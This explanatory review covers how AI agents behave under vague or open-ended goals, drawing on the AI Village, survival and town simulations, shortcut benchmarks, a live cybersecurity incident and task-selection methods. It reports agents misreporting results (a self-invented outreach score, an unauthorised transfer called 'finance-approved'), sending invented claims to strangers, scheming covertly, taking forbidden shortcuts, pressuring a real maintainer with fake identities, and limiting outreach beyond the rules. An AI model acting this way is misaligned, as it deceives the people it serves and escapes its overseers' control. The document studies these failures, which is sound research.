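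Agents asked repeatedly to improve their work often keep editing it, but they can also leave it alone without a special tool. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found that when a coding agent was run again on its own output, 80.7% of runs in one set of results and 69.1% in the other never changed after the first attempt. It also warns that a loop told to "keep improving" can spoil a solution that was already correct.

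### Proxy measures and variations

The third prediction from curiosity research was that agents adopt a proxy measure and push it up. The growth from 700 tests to 5,369 fits this prediction well, especially since the agent neglected the tests that would have been most informative to the owner, but it doesn't prove that the agent was aiming for a high count. The agent may have written tests in every pass because it usually does so when asked for quality. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that the number of tests no longer matters. An agent pursuing a number should switch to another one, while an agent acting from habit should keep writing tests.

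Agents also differ in what they treat as better code. Claude Code added about 17,000 comment lines to Gricha's app, whereas GPT-5.1 in *From Restructuring to Stabilization* removed nearly all inline comments. The prompts and programs differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model. Still, it suggests that agents don't share an obvious measure of good code, and different default tendencies would explain the contrast.

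The second prediction, that agents multiply variations they can produce at will, fits the thousands of tests, and the refactors that agents made and then undid. It fits the shrinking changes less well. Boredom could explain them in GPT-5.1's case, since a reward for learning progress also runs out as the agent masters its material, and GPT-5.1 had only one file to edit. Boredom is a weaker explanation for the strategist in Ou's pipeline, because a bored agent should turn to something new if it can. The strategist could propose any feature or a completely new design, but it chose to adjust the logs.

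## What happens when agents pursue broad goals for weeks?

Most of the agents described so far worked alone, for minutes or hours, on material that nobody else could change. The AI Village, a public experiment that AI Digest started in April 2025, puts models from competing developers into one group chat, gives them broad goals and leaves them running for months. Its agents have raised money and brought strangers together in a park. They have also abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets, reported successes that never happened and spent weeks struggling with problems they had caused. What an agent did depended heavily on its model, its notes and what the other agents told it.

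### Twenty-seven computers and a group chat

Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account. The organisers announce a new goal every one to four weeks, such as reducing global poverty "as much as you can". The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day, and had grown to 27 running for eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

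AI Village's FAQ describes a loop like Codex's, except that the loop continues after the agent writes a message. Each new prompt contains the agent's memory, the latest events in the Village and usually a screenshot of the agent's computer.

People have influenced some of what happened. Viewers could write in the chat until the summer of 2025, and the organisers still send up to four messages to steer the agents in a typical week.

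### Money, a park and 300 emails

Between April and December 2025, the organisers gave 16 goals to 19 models. According to AI Village's review of the year, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people, against a goal of 100, to a park in San Francisco for a performance of a story the agents had written. Viewers in the chat helped with both. Later, mostly without that help, the agents sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment that had no control condition, and attracted 98 subscribers to a blog.

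Some agents stopped pursuing their goals. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 worked on spreadsheets for weeks at a time, and *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* mentions o3 filling in 856 rows of one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong places. It published a plea for help, and the organisers eventually fixed its computer and persuaded it that it wasn't trapped.

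An error could also spread to the whole group. While planning the park event, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Every other agent came to treat the list as real, and each lost more than eight hours because of it.

In a more elaborate case, the agents built a tool in autumn 2025 that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, a charity, turned it down in separate replies to two Claude agents. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reasoned that the charity must have reviewed the tool in order to decline it, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Later emails claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool, and then that the charity was deploying it worldwide.

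Over two weeks of promoting this tool and a puzzle game, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained invented claims, including testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. GPT-5 sent seven emails, some with similar inventions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. Seven emails are too few to show that Gemini is more honest, because most of the Claude agents also started the game's campaign with accurate emails and began making false claims only after five to ten.

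In November 2025, the organisers had not yet found an agent that stated an intention to deceive and then did so. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about one summary in 1,700) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. This rate is a poor guide to how often the agents made false statements, because the organisers found no such intention in the reasoning behind the false emails. Before inventing one set of user numbers, the agent noted in its reasoning only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance".

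### Checking the record

A Claude model writes the stories on the Village's timeline, each with a warning that it may be inaccurate. In the summer of 2025, the goal was to design a test of open-ended goal pursuit and then take it. According to the story in AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, Claude Opus 4 quickly completed more than 50 benchmarks. The organisers' review says it had done only a fraction of them, and their earlier post describes programs with a front end and nothing behind it. The story seems to repeat the agent's reports unchecked.

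A case from September 2026 shows how inaccurate such reports can be. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from China, was assigned to build relationships with people who maintain open-source software. It made up a score for these relationships and raised it from 35 to 98.2 out of 100 in less than four hours. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) compared the score with the agent's logs and found no outside replies in that time. The agent had also taken credit for seven comments that other accounts had posted before it wrote anything. It later cut the score to about 30.

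GitHub's public pages showed none of the three comments that the agent's logs recorded as posted. The agent may still have posted them, because GitHub had banned some of the Village's accounts by June, according to the organisers' opening message in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot is run by AI models, so its findings also deserve some caution.

### Three weeks of free choice

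The organisers have let the agents choose their own goals several times, and three of these weeks are useful to compare. The opening messages, which people wrote, placed some limits on the choice.

- In AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), from October, the message ruled out documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs.
- In AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), from December, it asked for "something entirely new" and suggested emptying email inboxes as a side task.
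- In AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), from February, it asked for something new and urged agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" but to keep performing actions.

The table covers models with a recorded choice in at least two of the weeks. It relies on the machine-written stories, so its details are less certain than the wording of the messages. A dash means the model was absent or no choice is recorded for it in the story.

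| Model | October 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer-generated art | Philosophical letters to people | Website for an archive of the Village |
| GPT-5 | Archiving AI papers and verifying the copies | Emptying its inbox with a contact-management system | Program that checks calendar files |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | News tool, then a digest made by hand | Catalogue of supposed bugs, then a file transfer | Repairing an email script |
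| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Data visualisations | – | Guides and templates for the archive |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Philosophical letters to people | Article with a university researcher |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | Dashboard of Village activity | Dashboard of agents' contributions |
| GPT-5.1 | – | Emptying its inbox with a contact-management system | Safety rules for the Village |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | Catalogue of supposed bugs | Dashboard of faults in code repositories |
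| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | Published analyses | Playbooks for community projects |

DeepSeek-V3.2 made the most similar choices. It can't process images and works only through a command line, which may have narrowed its options. Claude Opus 4.5 worked with people on a piece of writing both times. GPT-5 changed subject every week but always chose orderly work such as filing and checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices varied the most. These similarities depend partly on how broadly the projects are described, since almost any two would fit some broad category.

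The December and February messages asked agents for something new, so a change of subject is only weak evidence that they weren't acting out of habit. Returning to the same kind of work despite that request is stronger evidence that they were. In October, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a framework for governing AI and a history of the Village, even though the message had ruled out documents. In December, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were free to choose their own task and chose the only concrete one the message suggested.

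The February message also affects how to interpret the agents' output that week, because it instructed them to keep acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had just joined, wrote 52 essays within a few days, and a handbook for the Village grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in one day. The agents' choice of subject is more informative than the volume. Although they had the whole internet, many of them wrote about the Village, including its history, its projects and how its agents work together. Szeider's agents wrote about their own situation when they had almost nothing else to work with, but agents evidently also tend to do this when they have alternatives. One reason may be that an agent's prompt is full of Village news. The retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that week also gave the agents a reason to look back.

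In October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made art that included a simulated flock, growing plants and the Game of Life, which are further examples of Claude choosing patterns that emerge from simple rules. However, the agent wrote the Game of Life to test a new way of pasting code, and a short, familiar program suits that purpose.

### How a mistake becomes a habit

After an agent in the Village has taken about 40 actions, the software encourages it to note what it wants to remember. The note goes onto the end of the agent's memory, and the agent starts again with that memory and little else. When the memory grows too long, the agent rewrites it to be shorter.

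Kozobarich, who follows the project from outside, argues that this process tends to keep conclusions and lose the doubts attached to them. If each rewrite keeps a conclusion 99% of the time and the warning that it is only a guess 90% of the time, then after ten rewrites the conclusion has a 90% chance of surviving and the warning has a 35% chance. By then, the agent will probably read its old guess as a fact.

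The organisers suspect that something like this happened to o3. Starting with an empty memory, it got stuck while opening a Twitter account and made up a placeholder username and password. If a later rewrite of its memory keeps the username but omits that it was invented, the agent will treat the account as real. The organisers checked how often agents invented placeholders and later treated them as real, and found that only o3 did this regularly. That could explain some of its other imaginary resources, such as a phone and a budget.

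An agent can also make a harmless note sound alarming when it rewrites its memory. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes a fundraiser in 2026 during which Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network were repeating themselves and listed the discussions to avoid. When it compressed its memory, it turned the list into a precaution against "context collapse within the simulation".

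Forgetting does not explain the false emails Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about Heifer. The model's memory contained both the charity's refusal and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and it used the claim without noticing the conflict.

Memory can also preserve a correction. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was attacking its computer. The organisers asked the other agents for help, who persuaded it to run simple network tests instead of dismantling its firewall. The tests succeeded, and Gemini withdrew the claim. This took nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, and the correction was still in its memory a week later. But Gemini then began to blame bugs for its difficulties, and it was no better at its goals than before. The correction seems to have removed one belief without changing the tendency to blame the computer, so that tendency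 probably didn't come from memory alone.

### What agents pass on to each other

Agents spread useful choices through the chat as well as errors. In a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and agents that copied these choices scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

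Agreement among agents can also make a project too large to carry out. In August 2025, the agents discussed how to use a tool for asking people to do tasks in the physical world. Kozobarich describes how a scavenger hunt turned within five minutes into a plan for buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a relay across 24 time zones, while the agents praised each other's ideas. Each addition made some sense given the ones before it.

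Once a group of agents has recorded a mistake, even the organisers can find it hard to correct. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them there was no such document, they took this as an attempt to deceive them. In a history of the Village, one agent later called the episode "a formative moment", in which the agents had trusted their shared experience over the authorities.

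The agents do sometimes correct each other, as they did with Gemini. Self-correction may also be easier when agents can test a claim by running code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that in a twelve-week experiment with 936 research agents, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

### Which failures faded

Newer models avoided several of the worst failures of 2025. In their review, the organisers found that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, had not abandoned goals for spreadsheets or invented resources, and that Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, making 18 exhibits for an online museum while the older model made 8. But agents still often became less effective once they had finished the most obvious tasks.

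Other habits changed form. GPT-5.4 didn't use spreadsheets but repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor events, which the organisers regard as busywork. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, the GPT agents turned to building infrastructure for the election. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

More capable agents did not always get better results either. When the organisers repeated the charity goal in 2026, the agents made better websites and a promotional video but raised only $510, about a quarter of the first total. The organisers attributed the drop mainly to reduced interest from people, who had been the main donors the first time. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents.

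The decline in unwanted emails may be due more to rules than to better judgement. Agents must now ask the organisers for permission before they contact strangers. By August 2026, though, the GPT-5.6 agents were limiting their own outreach more strictly than the rules required. One had filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, although its goal was outreach to other agents. AI Village's post from that month also reports that when agents were given a goal about maximising a score that summer, many considered changing how the score worked, and sometimes talked each other out of it.

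Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced most of the strangest behaviour of 2026. Both are old models with long memories, so their problems are weak evidence of what the newest models would do.

### Unpredictable screens and repeated messages

The first prediction from curiosity research was that agents dwell on unpredictable inputs. In the Village, the closest thing to a noisy television is a screen that doesn't respond as the agent expects. Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicked so often that its computer kept surprising it. In December 2025, when free to choose their own goal, it and Gemini 3 Pro catalogued the surprises under names such as "Search Bar Resistance". This is some of the best support for the prediction so far, but these errors had also been getting in the way of the agents' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been recording them in its memory as bugs for months, so it had a reason to study them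 even if it wasn't drawn to surprise. It also called the project "a waste of time" after an organiser explained that the errors were probably its own, even though the screen had become no easier for it to predict.

GPT-5.4's monitoring fits the prediction too, since other agents' activity is a live feed. Nobody has checked whether it would monitor an unchanging feed just as often. If it did, habit would be the better explanation.

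Under the fourth prediction, repetition is again evidence against curiosity. When something blocked Gemini 2.5 Pro, it posted nearly identical messages about waiting, hundreds of times according to the machine-written profile in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. It sometimes recognised the loop, writing "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." It evidently still had a record of its earlier messages, so forgetting doesn't explain the repetition. The agents that stuck with the first game they found are weaker evidence against curiosity, because they may not have mastered it.

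The Village supports the fifth prediction, about default tendencies, more strongly. Its goals ranged from selling T-shirts to debating, yet o3 kept returning to spreadsheets, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to bugs, and the Claude agents kept reporting exaggerated success. Nearly all the agents also share a scaffold, which removes a difference that complicated Ou's comparison of Claude Code with Codex, although the organisers gave the Gemini agents a few extra instructions about clicking.

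However, the Village has had only one instance of almost every model, each with its own accumulated memory. The organisers therefore treat their results as existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way but not how often it does. A habit that lasts for months in one instance may come from the model, or from a chance event in its first week that still influences it through its notes.

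Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception, because the organisers added a second copy with a different scaffold and its own memory. Over four months, the organisers noticed no major difference in competence between the two. In the free week of February 2026, one copy wrote an article with a university researcher inviting people to try other designs for AI villages, and the other compiled documents about the Village's history. They chose different projects on a shared theme, as one would expect if model and memory both mattered, but a single pair can't show how much each contributed. The organisers could find out by starting several copies of each model with empty memories, then giving some of them another model's notes. If a new Claude agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes started reporting bugs, the notes would be the cause.

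## Do vague goals lead agents to seek power or cause harm?

An agent with a vague goal could cause harm by seeking power, for example by gathering money or resisting shutdown. It could also overreach, breaking rules to finish a demanding task, or do damage through busywork such as sending unwanted email. There is good evidence of overreach, but mostly on tasks with clear goals. Busywork has caused many small harms. The evidence that vague goals lead to power-seeking is weak, and much of it comes from simulations in which agents were told they would die without resources.

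### Why almost any goal might favour power

Omohundro set out the classic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Its conclusion is known as *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same instruments, or means. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions because they serve it.
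2. Some means help with almost any goal. An agent can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off, and it can usually do more with extra money or computing power.
3. The agent is capable enough to see this and act on it.
4. Nothing else that guides the agent, such as obedience to its users, outweighs these benefits.

If all four hold, the agent will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, however harmless its goal is.

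Turner and colleagues gave the second premise a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either let its operator switch it off, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are given random values, so that every ranking is equally likely, being switched off ranks first in a quarter of the rankings. Staying on is therefore the best policy for three quarters of these possible goals. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, staying on is best for 99% of them. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries.

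These proofs count possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random, and training might favour the few that make an agent stop when asked. The proofs also describe optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal for any goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites two further objections from philosophers. These drives may be more limited in timing and strength than the classic accounts suggest, and agents with different goals may also need different means. Neither objection removes the concern, but both make it more important to test what agents actually do.

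### Does the argument apply without a settled goal?

The first premise is doubtful for an agent told to "do what you want". If the agent falls back on habits, it isn't choosing actions to serve a goal, so it has no reason to gather resources for one.

A defender of the argument could reply that an agent unsure of its future goals should keep its options open. In the example above, staying on leaves three outcomes to choose from later. But that reasoning would motivate only an agent that already cared about achieving whatever goals it might come to have.

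The argument applies better to an open-ended goal with a clear measure, such as maximising a bank balance, because more time and money always help. If the argument is right, the lack of an endpoint is more dangerous than vagueness about what to achieve.

*SchemeArena* (2026) offers some support for this. It measured how often four models schemed, which broadly means working covertly against the people overseeing them. They schemed in 74–81% of cases when the prompt included an explicit long-term goal, and still did so in 22–32% of cases with no such goal and no added pressure. The models, which included o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, and a prompt that stresses a long-term goal may also encourage a model to play the part of a scheming AI. In Szeider's much simpler set-up, no agent even asked for more capabilities.

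An agent might instead acquire goals during reinforcement learning, because that stage rewards results. Alparslan and colleagues looked for signs of this in 16 checkpoints of a small OLMo reasoning model. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 prompts on themes such as evading shutdown and self-replication. GPT-4o then judged whether the answers showed power-seeking or deceptive reasoning.

The share of answers showing this kind of reasoning was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after preference training. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. Rewarding correct answers therefore did not steadily increase this kind of reasoning. The peak is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that checkpoint. The later fall may partly reflect the 1,024-token limit on answers. Reinforcement learning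 often lengthens a model's reasoning, so some answers may have been cut off before reaching a plan. The test also measured only what the model wrote and gave it no opportunity to act.

### A survival test

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models in a simulated world where agents lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. The agents could move, collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt gave these rules but no goal.

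In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model.

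Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models learn survival habits from training on human writing. However, the prompt listed killing as a way to get energy, and the agents had few other options. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. They suggest the original attacks may reflect a real survival instinct rather than strategic game-playing, but the drop could also mean that the model continues whatever kind of story its prompt sets up.

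In another test, researchers told agents to fetch treasure. With a safe route, seven of the eight models obeyed in every trial. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, four models obeyed in only a third of trials. The three models that always obeyed got about half as far as on the safe route, so the poison apparently killed them before they reached the treasure. Agents that turned back may have recognised that they would die before completing the task, so their refusals are not clear evidence that they put self-preservation above an instruction.

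When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini settled near an energy source once the population reached its limit. The convergence argument would predict that they keep gathering energy, since a surplus is useful for almost anything.

### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. They made five copies of the town, put ten agents in each and ran them for 15 days. Four copies each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5 mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

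*Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company that built the town, says the town as a whole had no goal. Each agent had a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and was prompted with the ultimate goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software let agents break them. Agents could also vote to change the town's constitution.

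Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the prompt included a warning in capital letters that the agent would die at zero. Agents recharged by spending credits. Each started with only three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant.

The crimes in the table are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The last column counts claims to have no credits that the researchers confirmed were false by checking the town's accounts.

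| Town | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days | False claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 | 3 | 7 |

(The company's page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town.)

Credits were equally scarce in all five towns, so scarcity alone can't explain the differences between them. The study had no town with plentiful credits, so we can't tell how much of the crime was caused by scarcity. Scarcity clearly did lead agents to make false claims of poverty, asking others for credits while they still had unspent ones. The Claude agents, which committed no crimes, made the most such claims, though these came from only a handful of episodes.

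Thefts made up only 24 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, so most crimes there brought the attacker no credits. Agents could still benefit from violence because, according to the prompt, punching and intimidating others would restore their influence, another need they had to maintain. The same passage described violence as criminal.

Some roles also encouraged conflict. The conflict mediator had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist had instructions to "take what you can". In the Grok town, the violence began when the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator. The Claude agents had the same roles and attacked nobody, so whether these instructions led to violence depended largely on the model. This fits the prediction that models behave differently under the same instructions because their default tendencies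 differ.

Agents also influenced each other's behaviour. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's crimes. After one of them burned down a Claude agent's home twice, the Claude agent threatened it and stole from it twice. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them, but Grok agents also held only three of the ten roles in the mixed town.

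All ten GPT-5 mini agents died within a week, even though they knew they would die without energy and had tools to get it. This counts against the idea that every agent tries to survive, although they may have been unable to manage the task. In another case, a Gemini agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar overall patterns, but their detailed figures come from one run per town. They also used cheaper versions of the models, so the results are not a ranking of the companies' best systems.

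### When an agent should stop at enough

An agent could also cause harm by increasing one quantity when its task calls for balance. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models for this, in ten trials of 100 steps each. In some tasks, the agent had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. The agent saw its reward after every step, and the reward fell if the quantity was too low or too high.

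The models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. When they had two, they often began well but then drove one far past its target and sometimes neglected the other. One model increased its consumption at every step.

Another task had diminishing returns, so the best policy was to divide effort between two goods. For example, if the reward for each good is the square root of the amount harvested, harvesting 100 units of one good earns 10, while harvesting 50 units of each earns $2\sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1. The models often put all their effort into one good, though a hint about balance helped considerably.

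Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one measure without limit. But these agents lost reward by overshooting, so they weren't maximising the reward they could see. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta offer several explanations, including that the models increasingly imitated their own recent actions. A model that has raised its consumption several times may continue the sequence, much as Gemma 2 kept pressing whichever button filled its record. It would then cause the same harm through repetition rather than a desire for more.

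Pihlakas and colleagues also cite *Vending-Bench*, a test by Backlund and Petersson in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Profit is a clear measure of success, and the agent must manage stock, orders, prices and daily fees over a very long run. In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

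Backlund and Petersson note that many imagined AI disasters require an agent that can acquire capital. *Vending-Bench* tests that ability, but it can't show that agents seek money for their own purposes, because making money is the assigned task. Agents' early failures on the benchmark also show that they can stray from a goal even when success is clearly measured.

In a slot-machine study by Lee and colleagues, models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could set their own targets and bet sizes. The extra freedom evidently led to worse decisions, and the agents ended up with fewer resources.

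### Overreach on demanding tasks

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents on more ordinary work. They built seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The agent can scale back services or request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the required approval.

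Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers also changed one feature of the tasks at a time. Unless the table is marked otherwise, the comparison is with a version that forbade the shortcut and left the official route open.

| Change | Effect on shortcut rate (percentage points) |
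|---|---|
| Official route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rules about the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless, compared with permitted and useful | −7.6 |

These results suggest that agents take shortcuts partly because the shortcuts are useful, as the second and third premises of the convergence argument would predict. But when the researchers reviewed the transcripts, they confirmed 83 cases as shortcuts towards the assigned task and found no direct evidence of coherent plans against users' interests. In 74 of the 83 cases, the agent had tried the official route first.

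When the official route in the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents also misdescribed their actions. Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

The goals in these tasks were clear, and only the rules were ever vague. Making the rules vague raised the shortcut rate from 1.9% to 6.7%. Leaving rules out altogether had a much larger effect in *AM-Bench*, though agents in that test had access to forbidden tools.

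Agents' overreach has also extended beyond the test environment. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, set agents two cybersecurity challenges. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. The models were running with their safety filters off. The institute says the actions were in practice aimed at real people and organisations but failed, and that it knows of no real-world harm.

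Scientific American reports that most of this behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a small part from one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos agent created fake identities and tried to pressure an open-source maintainer into approving something malicious.

This is stronger evidence of overreach than any simulation, because the targets were real. But the agents had a definite challenge to complete, so it is much weaker evidence about vague goals. It also does not show that the agents wanted power for later use, because their actions were attempts to complete that challenge. They may also have mistaken the real people for part of the exercise, in which case telling them more clearly what was off limits might have helped.

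OpenAI's 2026 disclosures include cases closer to underspecification, in which agents interpreted routine instructions as giving them broader permission. An instruction can be clear about the task but leave the agent to guess how much authority it has. The disclosed incidents show that such misreadings happen, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many runs were uneventful.

### Side effects of busywork

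Vague goals contribute more directly to harm from busywork. If nobody says what counts as success, an agent may choose an activity that it can always do more of and that may involve other people. The AI Village's mostly false promotional emails are an example.

Such emails caused harm because the agents kept working, checked facts poorly and could email strangers. The convergence argument isn't needed to explain this, since the agents weren't trying to control anyone and the emails brought them little or nothing that would help with other goals.

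An agent can also do this kind of damage without contacting anyone. In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes contradicted simulated public-service records. A similar mistake in a real hospital's staffing plan could leave a ward short of nurses.

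## What keeps an open-ended agent producing something useful?

People who run agents on vague goals can supply some of what the goal leaves out. They can have a model judge which tasks are worth doing, measure the results with an outside test, let the agent ask questions, or limit how far it goes and how long it works. Outside tests have helped produce some of the most impressive results, but someone must define a good result in advance. Agents with more freedom have discovered things nobody knew to ask for, but they have also recorded mistakes that were left uncorrected.

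### A model's judgement in place of a novelty bonus

An agent rewarded for learning progress will avoid random noise but can still get stuck on trivial tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. Each pattern is new and learnable, so the agent always has another one to practise. To avoid this, a designer can use a language model's estimate of what people find worthwhile to choose the agent's next task.

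An early system of this kind played Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around GPT-4, and it worked in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 received the aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, a description of the agent's situation, and lists of the tasks it had completed and failed. It proposed a next task that should not be too hard.
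2. GPT-4 wrote a program to carry out the task, ran it in the game and revised it in response to errors.
3. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded and, if not, suggested what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system moved on to another task.
4. Successful programs went into a library, where later programs could reuse them.

The list of completed tasks worked much like a visit count, steering GPT-4 away from what the agent had already done. But it involved no reward or training, because the agent received the judgement only as text.

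Voyager, a Minecraft agent, found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. GPT-4 proposed its tasks, and a second instance of GPT-4 checked whether it had completed them. Voyager found 93% fewer items when the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with random tasks, and 73% fewer when they removed the checks. GPT-4 probably knew a lot about Minecraft from its training data, so a model might propose and check tasks less well in an unfamiliar world. Even in Minecraft, GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

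OMNI applied a model's judgement to reinforcement learning. It first gave each task $i$ a weight $\ell_i$ based on the agent's learning progress. A language model then labelled the task interesting or boring, which set a multiplier $m_i$ of 1 or 0.001. The probability of training on the task was

$$P(i) = \frac{m_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j m_j\,\ell_j}$$

Suppose "collect 7 wood" has a weight of 0.5 based on learning progress, "make a stone pickaxe" 0.3 and "collect 4 stone" 0.2. With these weights alone, the pickaxe task would be chosen 30% of the time. If the model labels the other two tasks boring, that share rises to 99.8%.

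Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete.

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | Interesting and boring tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 14 | 82 |

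The judge also helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks, probably because harder tasks require the same basic skills. But the researchers had made the boring tasks by adding numbers to interesting ones, so the judge mainly had to recognise near-duplicates, which is easier than deciding which of two different projects is more worthwhile.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) set a harder test by asking whether a model could pick out the theorems that mathematicians single out as main results, put on lists or give names. A 2024 open model saw only the statements of two theorems from the same field, one of these and one ordinary. It ranked them correctly in 76–81% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula using measurable features, such as the length of a theorem's proof and the range of fields it draws on, managed 78–83%. Combining the two gave 81–87%, so a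 model's judgement is useful but misses some of what the simple measurements capture.

### Judges that also give the grades

Later systems gave the judge a larger role. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model invents new tasks, and the system then makes a second check, comparing each task with the most similar ones in an archive before deciding whether to keep it. The second check helps because the archive is too long for the model to read in full when it invents a task.

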